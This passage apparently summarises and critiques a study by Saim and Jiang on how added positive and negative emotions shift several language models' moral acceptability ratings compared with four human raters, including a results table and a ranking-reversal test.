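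| Subject | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |

Negative emotions raised people's average rating and lowered the average ratings of five of the seven models. Saim and Jiang call this an alignment gap, but four raters are too few to establish how people in general react. The raters' individual changes for negative emotions ranged from −0.26 to +0.85, which gives a 95% interval for the average of about −0.5 to +1.0. Because that interval includes zero, dividing a model's change by the raters' average of 0.25 would be pointless. The models were also instructed to consider how much the added emotion altered the acceptability of the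 action, which may have enlarged their changes.

More and better human data would still not settle how much a model's ratings ought to change. Someone's joy at buying a puppy seems irrelevant to whether buying it is right, and by that standard GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash did well because their ratings barely changed. Remorse is different because it can show that a person recognises a wrong. It raised the ratings given by all four people and most models, and a model that ignored it might be missing a real consideration. Saim and Jiang leave open whether GPT-5.1's small changes reflect robustness or insensitivity.

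A second test used claims with an agreed verdict on whether they are reasonable. For example, expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner is reasonable on an anniversary, but not as a reward for cheating on him. Adding a negative emotion reversed Llama 3.1 8B's ranking of reasonable and unreasonable claims, in either direction, in 20% of the groups of claims, compared with 3% for GPT-5.1. Reversing a correct ranking is an error even if people do it too.
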